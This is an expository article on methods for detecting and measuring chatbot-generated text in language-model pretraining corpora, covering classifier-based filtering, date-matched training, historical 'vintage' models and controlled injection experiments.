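| Captured | Places | Followed by 7 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 3,000 | 900 | 30% |
| Later | 1,000 | 540 | 54% |
| Total | 4,000 | 1,440 | 36% |

A base model that gives 7 in 36 percent of cases matches this corpus. If generated text has 7 in 90 percent of cases, then 40 percent of the later places must be generated, because 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 90 is 54. That is 10 percent of all 4,000 places. The researcher could check this estimate by running a detector on the later pages. The calculation assumes that people's preference for 7 didn't change after 2021.

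How often something appears in the corpus affects what a model learns. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) found that models have a lower loss when completing phrases that are frequent in the training data. But the effect of frequency can also depend on the model's size. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes an experiment in which researchers mixed two artificial tasks into Dolma and trained OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models reliably learned the rare tasks. In the small ones, training on common text kept overwriting what they had learned. If a small model doesn't show a behaviour that appears in its corpus, the passages that show it may be too rare for a model of that size.

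The last step is to run the prompts on intermediate checkpoints, which is most useful at the boundary between training stages. If Olmo 3 starts replying like a chatbot only during midtraining, the instruction examples Ai2 deliberately added are a more likely cause than contaminated web pages. If it already replies that way at the end of pretraining, the midtraining data can't be the cause. Checkpoints from within pretraining are less informative, because developers usually shuffle the documents, so the model trains on both generated and human text throughout.

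### When the phrase is missing

Searching for stock chatbot phrases would give the most direct evidence about contamination, but the published search that best shows how much can be concluded from finding nothing concerns memorised text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues pretrained models and collected passages that the models could complete word for word. They searched the training data for these passages, deleted them and trained new models. If exact matches explained the completions, the new models should have been unable to complete the passages.

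The number of memorised passages grew with model size:

| Parameters | Memorised passages |
|---|---|
| 304 million | 76,648 |
| 774 million | 116,270 |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 |

After the researchers deleted every exact match, the retrained model still completed about 40 percent of the passages. For the largest model, that would be about 70,000 passages that an exact search of its training data would not find. A stricter filter, which also deleted text sharing shorter runs of tokens with a passage, cut the figure to about 1 percent, or about 1,800 passages. The poster for *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* describes the remaining passages as mostly simple patterns and templates.

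So most of the 40 percent came from near copies that exact search had missed. Chatbot replies are similar, because the same refusal appears online in thousands of slightly different wordings. A search for one wording may find nothing even though the model learned it from the others.

The team also fine-tuned existing Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on altered versions of a text. The alterations, such as random capital letters, ensured that no run of tokens above a set length matched the original. After about ten training steps, the models could complete the original word for word. Finding no matches in a corpus therefore shows only that a particular string is absent.

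### When a model has selected the human text

Language models can also influence a corpus without writing any of it. Many developers now keep only the web pages that a classifier rates highly, and the classifier often learned from ratings or examples that a language model supplied. If people wrote all the selected pages, no search or detector will find this influence.

FineWeb-Edu is the best documented case. Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these scores and kept the rest for testing. They ran the classifier on all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. On the test pages, the classifier had an F1 score of 82 percent, which combines the share of good pages it found with the share of its picks that were good. Llama's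 ratings served as the correct answers, so this score measures agreement with Llama, not educational value.

The selection made pages on education and history more common and pages on business, entertainment and travel rarer. A model with 1.71 billion parameters scored 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions, when trained on FineWeb-Edu and 46 percent when trained on FineWeb.

A filter like this could make a base model sound more like an assistant, just as a safety filter can raise the share of refusals. Suppose 5 percent of human pages explain things in a patient, orderly way, and the classifier keeps 60 percent of these pages but only 7 percent of the others. Pages of this kind then make up 31 percent of the filtered corpus, even though none of the text is generated.

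DCLM's classifier is more worrying. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists its positive examples as OpenHermes-2.5, a set of instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Language models wrote most of OpenHermes-2.5. The negative examples were ordinary web pages, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025). The classifier thus learned to score pages higher when they resemble a chatbot's answers, and DCLM kept the top 10 percent. OLMo 2's web pages date from before 2023, but because this classifier selected them, they are a poor baseline for how people write on the web, even if people wrote nearly all of them.

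*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extended both classifiers to other languages. Even a version trained only on English ratings selected better training data than data chosen without a classifier. The first Dolma corpus is an exception, because Soldaini and colleagues decided against model-based quality filters and used simple rules, such as removing paragraphs that don't end in punctuation. They did remove sentences that a classifier marked as toxic, so their corpus isn't free of classifier-based selection either.

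There seems to be no published test of whether these classifiers also favour generated pages over human ones, though DCLM's choice of examples makes it likely. A researcher could test this at little expense by taking several thousand web pages from before 2022, having several chatbots rewrite each one at the same length with the same facts, and running the classifier on both versions. If 9 percent of the originals and 18 percent of the rewrites pass, the filter roughly doubles the odds that a page in the corpus is generated. Rewrites are tidier than much of the generated text online, so the researcher should repeat the test on generated pages from the web whose origin is known.

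### When a passage matches

Finding a passage in the training corpus doesn't show that it caused the model's behaviour. The model might have learned the same thing from other documents, or put the sentence together from common parts. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users of OLMoTrace not to interpret the documents it retrieves as having a causal effect on the output.

A match is more informative if the researcher knows the baseline rate, which can be measured in human writing on the same topics from after the corpus ends. Generated text tends to match more often than human text, at least for longer phrases. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* found this for runs of more than four tokens. The size of the difference also depends on the comparison group. Ai2 reports a search of top-selling self-published books for rare expressions from existing books. Self-published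 books with substantial AI text contained 4.4 percentage points more of these expressions than those without, but 22.5 points more than prize-winning or nominated literature.

Training-data attribution gets closer to cause, because it estimates how much each document changed the model. Let L(d) be the model's loss on a training document d, and L(q) its loss on a test answer q. A small training step of size η on d changes the loss on the answer by approximately

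ΔL(q) ≈ −η · ∇L(d) · ∇L(q)

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of how fast the loss changes with each weight. If the product of the two gradients is positive, training on the document makes the answer more likely, even when the two have no phrase in common.

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied a refined version of this approach to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They sorted 5.68 million Dolma 3 documents into 576 groups by topic and format, and estimated which groups supported social reasoning and which supported science and mathematics. They then checked the estimates by unlearning, or training the finished model further so that it loses what it learned from chosen documents. Ai2 reports that unlearning the flagged documents lowered the score on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, more than unlearning random documents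 from the same category did.

The random documents make this result convincing, since unlearning almost anything does some damage to a model. A researcher could apply the same check to chatbot-like replies by unlearning suspected chatbot pages and, for comparison, human pages on the same topics. But unlearning a page differs from never having trained on it, because a model that had never seen the suspected pages might have learned the same replies from other pages. The researcher could find out only by training the model again without the suspected pages.

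## Training matched models on text of different dates

Searching a corpus can find the passages that probably caused a model's behaviour, but confirming this requires another model that wasn't trained on them. The simplest way to get one is to train on old text. A researcher collects web text from two dates, trains a model on each set with the same architecture, objective and settings, and gives both models the same tests. This removes the differences between developers that make released models hard to compare, so any gap in the results comes from the text or from chance.

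### What to keep the same

Researchers can easily hold architecture, parameter count, number of tokens and training settings constant by reusing the same configuration file. Data processing takes more care, because the same program can treat old and new text differently.

A tokenizer built from 2019 text cuts "ChatGPT" into several pieces, while one built from 2024 text may keep it whole. One tokenizer should therefore serve both models, preferably built from equal amounts of old and new text. If the tokenizers have to differ, the loss per token is no longer comparable, and the usual replacement is

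bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × B)

where L is the total log loss on a passage, in natural logarithms, and B is the length of the passage in bytes. The result doesn't depend on how a tokenizer cuts the passage.

Removing duplicates across snapshots instead of within each one can do more damage. Hugging Face's online report on the *FineWeb* corpus describes a test on a snapshot from late 2013. The team trained one model on the tenth of the text that survived deduplication across snapshots and another on the text that was removed, and the second model was better. The surviving text contained more adverts and lists of keywords. Comparing 2013 with 2023 in that version of the corpus would mostly have measured the effect of the order in which the team processed the snapshots.

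### Two models for each of 96 snapshots

While testing filters, the FineWeb team noticed that some snapshots produced much better models than others. It then trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on each of 96 snapshots. Each model trained on its own random sample of 27 billion tokens, drawn from the snapshot after basic filtering. For each snapshot, the team averaged the benchmark scores of the last three checkpoints from both runs. The experiment took over 60,000 hours on H100 GPUs.

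Models trained on some snapshots did far worse than models trained on others, and those trained on the last few did well. The team looked for causes in each snapshot's most common web addresses and in leaked benchmark questions, but found no conclusive explanation.

It then asked whether generated text might be improving the results of models trained on the recent snapshots. The team had no reliable detector, so it counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses: "delve", "as a large language model", "it's important to note", "rich tapestry", "intertwined", "certainly!" and "dive into". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until snapshot 2023-14, which dates from around the start of April 2023, and then rose steeply. Articles about chatbots and people picking up the phrases may explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it. The counts don't measure how much of the text was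 generated. According to Visokay and colleagues' figures, about 7 percent of web pages contained generated or AI-edited text in April 2024, when Common Crawl released the newest of the 96 snapshots.

Hugging Face concluded that this simple test couldn't show that generated text improves a corpus, but that the text "does not seem to drastically harm it". It added that the result might not hold for much larger training runs. This is a fair reading of the scores, which cover only small models, a period when the share of generated text was still low, and one kind of measurement.

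Benchmark scores from the 192 models do not show whether newer web text changes calibration, distributional fidelity or the tendency to reply like a chatbot. A multiple-choice benchmark counts a question as correct if the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the others, by any margin. Suppose two models each answer 70 percent of four-option questions correctly. One always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.70, and the other gives it 0.40 and each of the other three 0.20. They have the same benchmark score, but the first has a calibration error of zero and the second an error of 0.30. Distributional fidelity is even further from what a benchmark measures. If generated text raised a model's probability of picking 7 as a random number from 30 to 36 percent, school science questions would not detect the change.

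The experiment does contain something useful for anyone who wants to test these things. Most of the 96 snapshots predate 2022, and the differences among them can't come from chatbots. They show how much a score moves from one crawl to another for other reasons, and a recent snapshot has to fall well outside that range before generated text becomes a plausible cause. The paired runs also give an estimate of chance variation. With scores a_i and b_i for the two models of snapshot i, and N snapshots, the variance between runs on the same snapshot is

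s² = Σ_i (a_i − b_i)² / 2N

Averaging three checkpoints from each run smooths the scores, but there are still only two independent runs, because checkpoints from the same run share their data and starting weights.

Many laboratories could afford a smaller version with four snapshots from before 2022 and four recent ones. Two runs per snapshot would produce 16 models. Training all of them would take about 5,000 hours on one H100 at Hugging Face's rate.

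### Tests have a date too

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) had already used this design to study the age of data in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They rebuilt C4, Google's filtered web corpus, from Common Crawl snapshots of different years and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on these versions. They then fine-tuned each model on tasks with dated examples, such as news summaries and tweets, and tested it on examples from different years.

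Models did worse on test data that was either older or newer than their pretraining text. Fine-tuning on the task didn't remove the deficit, which was larger in the 1.5-billion-parameter models than in the 20-million-parameter ones. The study appeared in May 2023, so hardly any of its web text can have come from ChatGPT, and the difference in age alone was enough to produce a gap.

This is awkward for a test of contamination, because the natural choice of human reference text is an archive from before 2022. A model trained on text from 2019 has an advantage on such a test even if nobody has ever published a word of chatbot text. The remedy is to test both models on verified human text from both dates. The numbers here are invented:

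| | Error on human text from 2019 | Error on human text from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on 2019 text | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Model trained on 2024 text | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The newer model looks worse by 0.04 if both models are tested only on 2019 text. When a test on 2024 text is added, each model does better on text from its own period and their average errors are equal, so there is no sign that generated text did harm. The 2024 test is hard to build because it needs text that people certainly wrote.

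Longpre and colleagues also measured the web text itself and found that newer text was more diverse and less toxic but scored lower on a quality classifier. The classifier was trained to favour text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, so a lower score means the text was less like those sources.

### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

The same design can use much earlier cutoff dates. "Vintage" models train only on text from before some historical date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) announced talkie, the largest such model at the time. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. The developers chose that cutoff because American copyright on works from before then has expired.

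Talkie's developers also trained a twin with the same architecture and amount of computation, using FineWeb instead of historical text. Talkie did worse than its twin on average. The two performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy, but talkie was well behind on knowledge. Removing questions that made no sense from the standpoint of 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Scanning errors probably explain some of the rest. All of talkie's training text came through optical character recognition, which converts images of pages into text. In separate experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Cleaning the machine transcriptions with simple rules raised this to 70 percent. The twins trained with equal computation, but a model learns less from a token of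 damaged text than from a clean one. The comparison would be fairer if similar errors were added to the web text used to train talkie's twin.

Talkie's base model can serve as another clean case. If it refused requests or favoured the number 7, modern web text would be an unlikely cause. If it did neither, that could be because its corpus also lacks web forums, computer code and nearly a century of writing.

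Prompts also affect what vintage models produce. When Levine and colleagues included some Python programs in the prompt as examples, their models solved a few programming problems, although Python did not exist in 1930. The correct programs were single simple lines or small changes to the examples. For instance, talkie turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. Similarly, a prompt full of polite question-and-answer exchanges could produce chatbot-like replies from a model trained on no chatbot text, so a test of the base model should use few or no examples.

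### Separating unfamiliar topics from unfamiliar style

A model trained on old text may fail a modern test because it lacks knowledge of the subject or because the test's modern wording differs from its training data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a way to distinguish these two causes. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, repeated about two and a half times. Nearly 98 percent of the text comes from books in Harvard's library.

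They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short description. A keyword filter removed questions that need knowledge from after 1800. The remaining 5,362 of the 10,042 questions cover timeless subjects such as cooking, fishing and family life. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote some of these in older prose, which gave 2,048 questions. For example, baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. The table gives the percentage each model answered correctly.

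| Model | Training text up to | Original | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in older style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| talkie | 1930 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Removing modern topics changed little. When Claude rewrote the questions in an older style, both modern models scored lower and the historical ones scored higher, though talkie's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. TypewriterLM trailed GPT-2 XL by 12.7 points on the original test, 12.0 without modern topics, and 1.2 in the older style. If the rewriting had only made the questions easier or harder, all the models' scores should have moved in the same direction.

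The rewritten set contains fewer questions than the filtered one, so part of each change in the table could be due to which questions remained. Luo and colleagues therefore also compared the same 2,048 questions before and after rewriting, and the changes remained significant for every model except talkie.

So style explains most of this gap, whereas topic explained about half of talkie's deficit on tests that depend more on knowledge. Text from 2019 and 2024 also differs in style and topic, though less, and anyone comparing the two could use the same method. But in a study of chatbot text, a chatbot should not do the rewriting, because its version would resemble the newer model's training data, and the newer model might do better for that reason alone.

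### Moving the cutoff by a known amount

Most vintage models are released individually. A series of models that differ only in cutoff date is a better control, and *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a small series trained on Classical Chinese. The paper's main model has 983 million parameters and was trained on 12,262 books that Liu had selected as written before 1840. The series consists of three models with 294 million parameters each. The first was trained only on books from before 1644, the second on the 1840 corpus, and the third on the 1840 corpus plus 34.3 million characters of later text, mostly court records, which enlarged the corpus by 2.7 percent.

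The test text was a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927, which narrates events year by year from 1645 to 1911. None of the three models had read it, though they had read many of its sources. Liu measured the bits each model needed per character, h_M, and divided by the bits that a modern reference model needed, h_R. The effect of the cutoff is then

ratio = (h_M / h_R for events after 1840) / (h_M / h_R for events up to 1820)

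This is a difference-in-differences calculation that uses division instead of subtraction. Modern models without a historical cutoff scored between 0.99 and 1.01. The 1840 model in the series scored 1.33 and the model with later records scored 1.16, so adding those records roughly halved the excess over 1.

The two models predicted events almost equally well in each decade up to the 1810s, with differences of at most 2 percent. The 1840 model was 7 percent worse for the 1820s, 9 percent worse for the 1830s and 10 to 20 percent worse after that. When Liu trained the 1840 model a second time, the two runs stayed within 3 percent of each other in every decade, which shows that the gap from the 1820s onward is larger than ordinary variation between runs.

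The corpus runs to 1840, but the gap opens in the 1820s because officials waited until 1856 to compile the court records of the reign that began in 1821. A corpus can thin out well before its official cutoff, as did the training data of the released models that Cheng and colleagues dated.

The later records changed predictions only for the decades they described. Chatbot text should similarly affect mainly prompts that resemble it. Averaging scores over many topics could easily hide such an effect.

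Researchers in finance have built longer series of models to avoid lookahead bias, the error in which a model trained on news from 2015 can appear to forecast share prices in 2014. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) released models with a cutoff for every year from 1999 to 2024. According to Luo and colleagues, the families built for finance are trained on roughly 100 billion tokens per year, and the largest model has 4 billion parameters. Such a family includes models for more than twenty cutoff years before ChatGPT, which researchers can compare with the models for later years.

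An automatic judge compared the fine-tuned models' answers to 805 instructions with those of a small Qwen chat model. The 1999 model won 12.6 percent of comparisons, the 2010 model 16.2 percent and the 2024 model 16.8 percent. Most of the improvement had come by 2010, too early for chatbot text to be the cause, but a reader who saw only the 1999 and 2024 figures might credit chatbot text with it. Each rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so these differences are not much larger than chance would produce.

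### How later text gets in

Every one of these projects tried to exclude later text, and most of them found some anyway.

Library catalogues often list a periodical under the year it began, so a volume from decades later can pass a filter on that year. TypewriterLM reproduced the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, which Luo and colleagues traced to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version of the model generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which the catalogue dates to 1789.

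Libraries and archives also add their own text. Scans of old books contain ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors. A model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still printed "Digitized by Google". Levine and colleagues also found that transcription programs based on language models tend to insert modern facts.

Liu's first attempt failed because the books had no dates. A program assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. It therefore placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. The resulting corpus was supposed to reach 1840, but it had very little text from after 1644 and contained thousands of references to late nineteenth-century reigns. For the second attempt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 dated most of the books from their titles, categories and opening characters. It wrote none of the training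 text, but its dates determined which books were included.

A volume from 1918 or 1964 in a corpus with a 1913 cutoff does little harm to a study of chatbot text, because it still predates chatbots. The same dating error would be serious if the cutoff were near the end of 2021. For instance, if a researcher dated web pages by the year their site first appeared, chatbot text would enter an archive that looked clean.

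### Looking for leakage in the trained model

The earlier checks on an archive apply to the text before training. Once a model exists, the researcher can also test what it knows.

A common method measures how well a model predicts descriptions of events from different years. Talkie predicted descriptions of events after 1930 less well, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. This pattern shows that most later text is missing from the training data, but it can't rule out a small amount, and Talkie does contain information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany.

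The curve can also mislead when the test switches from one source to another. Liu's failed first model became suddenly worse at predicting events from 1644 onward, roughly where its corpus thins out, but the jump came from the test switching to a different history book at that year. The model did just as badly on the second book's account of the years just before 1644.

Asking direct questions gives clearer evidence, provided that the model can answer questions about events it did read about. Luo and colleagues used Wikipedia's timelines to write 1,744 such questions. The better of TypewriterLM's two tuned versions answered 6.2 percent of the 576 questions about earlier events correctly, with the right year and some further detail, and 0.1 percent of the 1,168 about later ones. That is about 36 events and one event. The leak looks negligible until one allows for the model's poor memory:

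(1 / 1,168) / (36 / 576) = 0.014

If the model's recall is as good for later events as for earlier ones, its corpus covers about 1.4 percent of later events as thoroughly as earlier ones. This estimate is weak because it rests on a single event, but 1.4 percent is a better guide than 0.1 percent.

The models trained by He and colleagues do well on a narrower check. Given a list of recent American presidents and the years they took office, the models named the next one in 67 of 83 cases before their cutoffs and in none of 73 after. Since the models could usually answer for dates before their cutoffs, the zero is evidence against leakage of later text into their training data, although the check covers only one of the best-known facts of each period.

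Cleaning rules need independent checks. After Liu deleted passages containing certain late names, a search for most of those names found nothing, which confirmed only that the program had deleted them. A search for other signs of late text found at least four books that were probably too recent, prefaces dated in the 1840s, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924. None of Liu's tests of the finished model would have detected this material. A contamination study should therefore keep some chatbot phrases out of the filter and use them only to check the result.

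### How post-training brings generated text back

Most of these teams also made a version of their model that answers questions. Training such a version usually requires sample conversations, and nearly all the convenient collections of these contain chatbot text.

He and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 425,000 conversations, which GPT-4.1 had screened to keep only those that somebody could have written with knowledge from before 2000. But GPT-3 had generated 67,136 of them. The screen didn't check who wrote a conversation, so even the chat model with a 1999 cutoff was trained on generated text. This doesn't matter much for forecasting share prices, but it disqualifies the chat models as controls for generated text.

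Levine and colleagues were more careful, beginning with etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and other old books with a regular structure. They then trained talkie on its own answers, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge which were better, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The judging alone affected the model's style. After that stage, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters answered in numbered lists, as many web articles and chatbots do.

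Luo and colleagues set the strictest rule, which allowed an answer to contain only words from the historical passage it was based on and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". The rule keeps out modern vocabulary, but it controls sentence structure less well and might not exclude a stock refusal, which consists mostly of ordinary words. Claude Opus also wrote the instructions for the first thousand examples.

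For tests of contamination, then, only the base versions of vintage models are safe to use.

### What changes together

Even with perfect dating and matched training, a gap between two dates combines several effects:

gap = topic + style + page quality + generated text

The experiment measures only the combined effect of changes in topic, style, quality and the amount of chatbot text. Training on more snapshots helps a little to separate them, because the first three were already changing before 2022, when there was almost no chatbot text. A researcher can extend those earlier trends and see whether recent snapshots depart from them. But chatbots also changed topic, style and quality, for instance by making it easier to fill pages with text nobody needed, so a departure after 2022 could come from any of the four.

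A date comparison can reveal more if it covers parts of the web where the AI-generated share of text grew at different rates. Visokay and colleagues estimate that by August 2026 this share was 11.6 percent on the most-linked domains and 27.5 percent on the least-linked ones. A researcher could train four models, one on old text and one on new text from each group of domains, and check whether behaviour changed more for the least-linked group.

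In the invented random-number example, if we treat shares of pages as shares of text, the best prediction for 7 in ordinary prose would rise from 30 to 37 percent in the first group and from 30 to 46.5 percent in the second. This 9.5-point difference would be large enough to measure. In chat format, where the context is 400 times as common in generated text, the predictions would reach 88.9 and 89.6 percent. Both groups would have changed greatly, but they would differ by only 0.7 points, so comparing them would reveal almost none of the change.

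The comparison also assumes that the two groups changed in parallel, which is doubtful because they contain such different kinds of site. Avoiding this assumption requires keeping the date fixed and varying only the amount of generated text in the corpus.

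## Adding known amounts of generated text and retraining

In an injection experiment, the researcher starts with a corpus from before chatbots, replaces a chosen fraction of it with generated text, trains a model on the result, and repeats this for other fractions. All the human text comes from the same period, and only the amount of generated text changes. The researcher doesn't need a detector, because they know exactly how much generated text they added.

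### The procedure

1. Assemble a clean corpus, for example 20 billion tokens from Common Crawl snapshots up to the end of 2021, and fix the tokenizer, architecture and training settings.
2. Choose the generators and prompts, and generate enough text for the largest dose.
3. Choose the doses. Steps of a factor of ten, such as 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, work well because for prompts in chat format most of the response should come below 1 percent.
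4. For each dose, take out human documents at random and put in the same number of generated tokens, so that the total stays at 20 billion.
5. Build a control arm, a second set of corpora in which human text on the same topics and in the same format replaces the removed documents.
6. Train at least three models on each corpus with different random seeds. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the documents, and should also decide which documents go in and out.
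7. Test the base models with prompts and scoring rules fixed in advance.

The control arm matters most when the generated text looks unlike the rest of the corpus. Suppose clean models answer 7 in 30 percent of cases when asked for a random number. The rate rises to 50 percent in models trained with 1 percent chatbot conversations, and to 35 percent in models trained with 1 percent human conversations in the same layout. Then 5 of the 20 added percentage points come from training on conversations of any kind, and the other 15 come from the chatbot. The human conversations could be old forum threads, interviews and customer-support logs, relabeled with the same speaker labels.

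### What a dose consists of

Whether generated text replaces human text or is added to it hardly matters at a dose of 0.1 percent, but matters a great deal at 50 percent. *REER-PT* (2026), an example of adding, compared two models with 680 million parameters, one trained on about 523 billion tokens and the other on about 542 billion, because annotations had lengthened part of the second corpus. The paper treats the extra length as part of the method it evaluates. That is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to annotate, but it leaves open how much of any difference between the models comes from training on 3.6 percent more tokens.

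Training on three corpora can separate the effect of adding generated text from the effect of using it in place of human text. The first corpus has 18 billion human tokens, the second has the same 18 billion plus 2 billion generated tokens, and the third has the same 18 billion plus 2 billion more human tokens. Comparing the second with the first shows the effect of addition, and comparing the second with the third shows the effect of substitution.

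Most contamination consists of ordinary web pages, so generated articles, product descriptions and blog posts resemble it most closely. Chat transcripts are probably much rarer online, but they contain the refusals and self-introductions that researchers studying chatbot-like behaviour are looking for. Transcripts should be tested in a separate arm, because researchers couldn't tell which kind of text the model learned from if the corpus contained both.

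Contamination is spread throughout pretraining, while deliberate synthetic data is often added near the end. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added generated documents about AI systems to the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding the documents late changed the base models' behaviour more than spreading them throughout training, even though the late versions used only about a tenth as much generated text. In one version, the documents made up 0.1 percent of all training tokens but half of the last billion. Researchers should therefore report how much generated text they add at each training stage, and mix it in evenly when they want to imitate contamination.

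Researchers can have a chatbot write the added pages from only a topic, or have it rewrite existing human pages. Rewriting makes the control arm easy to build, because the original pages serve as the control. The rewritten pages also resemble the AI-edited text that Visokay and colleagues include in their count of generated pages. But they keep much of the human author's content, so using them may understate the effect of pages that a chatbot wrote from scratch.

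The prompt used to generate text can matter as much as the amount of generated text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them human web text and half generated by rewriting text from the same web dataset. The average score on 12 benchmarks was 11.8 when the generator was told to extract knowledge from each page, and 15.3 when it was told to write a mathematical word problem with a solution. Human text from that dataset alone gave 11.8, so the first prompt produced no improvement and the second produced a gain of 3.5 points.

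The size of the generator mattered less. With the mathematics prompt, the score was 13.8 for a generator with 270 million parameters, 15.3 for one with a billion and 14.8 for one with 27 billion. These scores don't establish that a small open model can stand in for ChatGPT in a study of contamination, because they don't show whether two generators refuse in the same words or favour the same random number. Earlier tests found that different chatbots favour different numbers. Several of the chatbots that people were using to write web pages would be better generators for such a study.

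### Effects on loss and benchmark scores

*Studying the impacts of pre-training using ChatGPT generated text on downstream tasks* (Anand, 2023) reports one of the earliest of these experiments. Anand took about 25,000 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, gave ChatGPT each article's summary, and asked for a new article of the same length. He then trained one model on the human articles and one on ChatGPT's. The two corpora matched closely in topic, format and size, a kind of control that many later experiments lack.

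The generated articles had a much smaller vocabulary, with about 90,000 different words against 159,000, but the models did about equally well after fine-tuning. The model trained on ChatGPT's articles classified 85.8 percent of film reviews correctly, and the other model 85.1 percent. Differences in finding names and answering questions were not statistically significant. The abstract reports no significant effect of generated text, but a test in the thesis found that the difference on film reviews, which favoured the generated text, was significant.

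That test doesn't settle the question either. Anand repeated the fine-tuning on different halves of the data but pretrained only one model on each corpus, so the 0.7-point difference could be variation between two pretraining runs. The models were also versions of RoBERTa, which learns to fill in missing words, so they were not base models.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, ran a far larger experiment, with more than 1,000 models. They started from unfiltered Common Crawl text and used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to make three kinds of generated text: pages rewritten in clear English, pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters. In the main experiment, generated text made up 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent of the corpus. They trained about 400 further models, with 200 million to 1 billion parameters, on ten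 proportions of generated text, including 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 percent.

The main measure was log loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 kinds of English text from the Pile. A training mix with about 30 percent clearly rewritten text gave the lowest loss. When a third of the corpus was rewritten text, models reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least with large amounts of training data. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, and textbook chapters alone were notably worse. For the smaller models and corpora, the best share of textbook chapters was often below 5 percent.

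Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 50-billion-token mixtures of human text from Dolma and textbook-like text from Cosmopedia, which a Mixtral model had generated. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 24.3 with only human text to 30.7 with the largest share of generated text tested below 100%, and to 46.1 with only generated text.

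The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Kang and colleagues also found harm from generated textbook chapters. Their web text was unfiltered, so rewriting it may have helped mainly by cleaning it up. Dolma's developers, by contrast, had already filtered their corpus.

Zhu and colleagues' experiment changes both authorship and genre. When generated text replaced all the human text, perplexity on proceedings of the European Parliament, which the Pile contains in many languages, rose from 30.7 to 129.8. This is probably because the generated text consists of English textbook chapters, from which a model learns very little about languages such as Danish. A control arm trained on human-written textbooks would show how much of the damage comes from genre.

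Kang and colleagues' best dose of 30 percent is compatible with the mixture derivation, because their models were far from perfect predictors. In the derivation, a perfect predictor does best on human text when its corpus contains only human text. If clear, tidy pages help an imperfect model learn English faster, its average loss can fall even while some of its predictions move away from human frequencies.

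Such a change would barely affect average loss. If a model gives the number 7 a probability of 36 percent where the human figure is 30 percent, and the other numbers keep their relative frequencies, its log loss rises by about 0.008 each time the context occurs. If the context occurs once in a million tokens, the average loss rises by 0.000000008.

The best dose of generated text can differ even between two ordinary performance measures. In experiments at the 200-billion-token scale, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that perplexity kept falling as more generated text was added, while most question-answering scores were highest at about 75 billion generated tokens. Whether a dose appears to help or harm therefore depends on the test, and a test of calibration or distributional fidelity could give a different result.

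### Small doses aimed at one behaviour

An experiment can show much larger effects when the generated text and the test concern the same narrow behaviour. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, repeated 20 times. They picked nine grammatical constructions on which the model did worse than chance. For each one, they had a language model write stories, articles and other documents containing the construction, then replaced 1 percent of the corpus with these documents.

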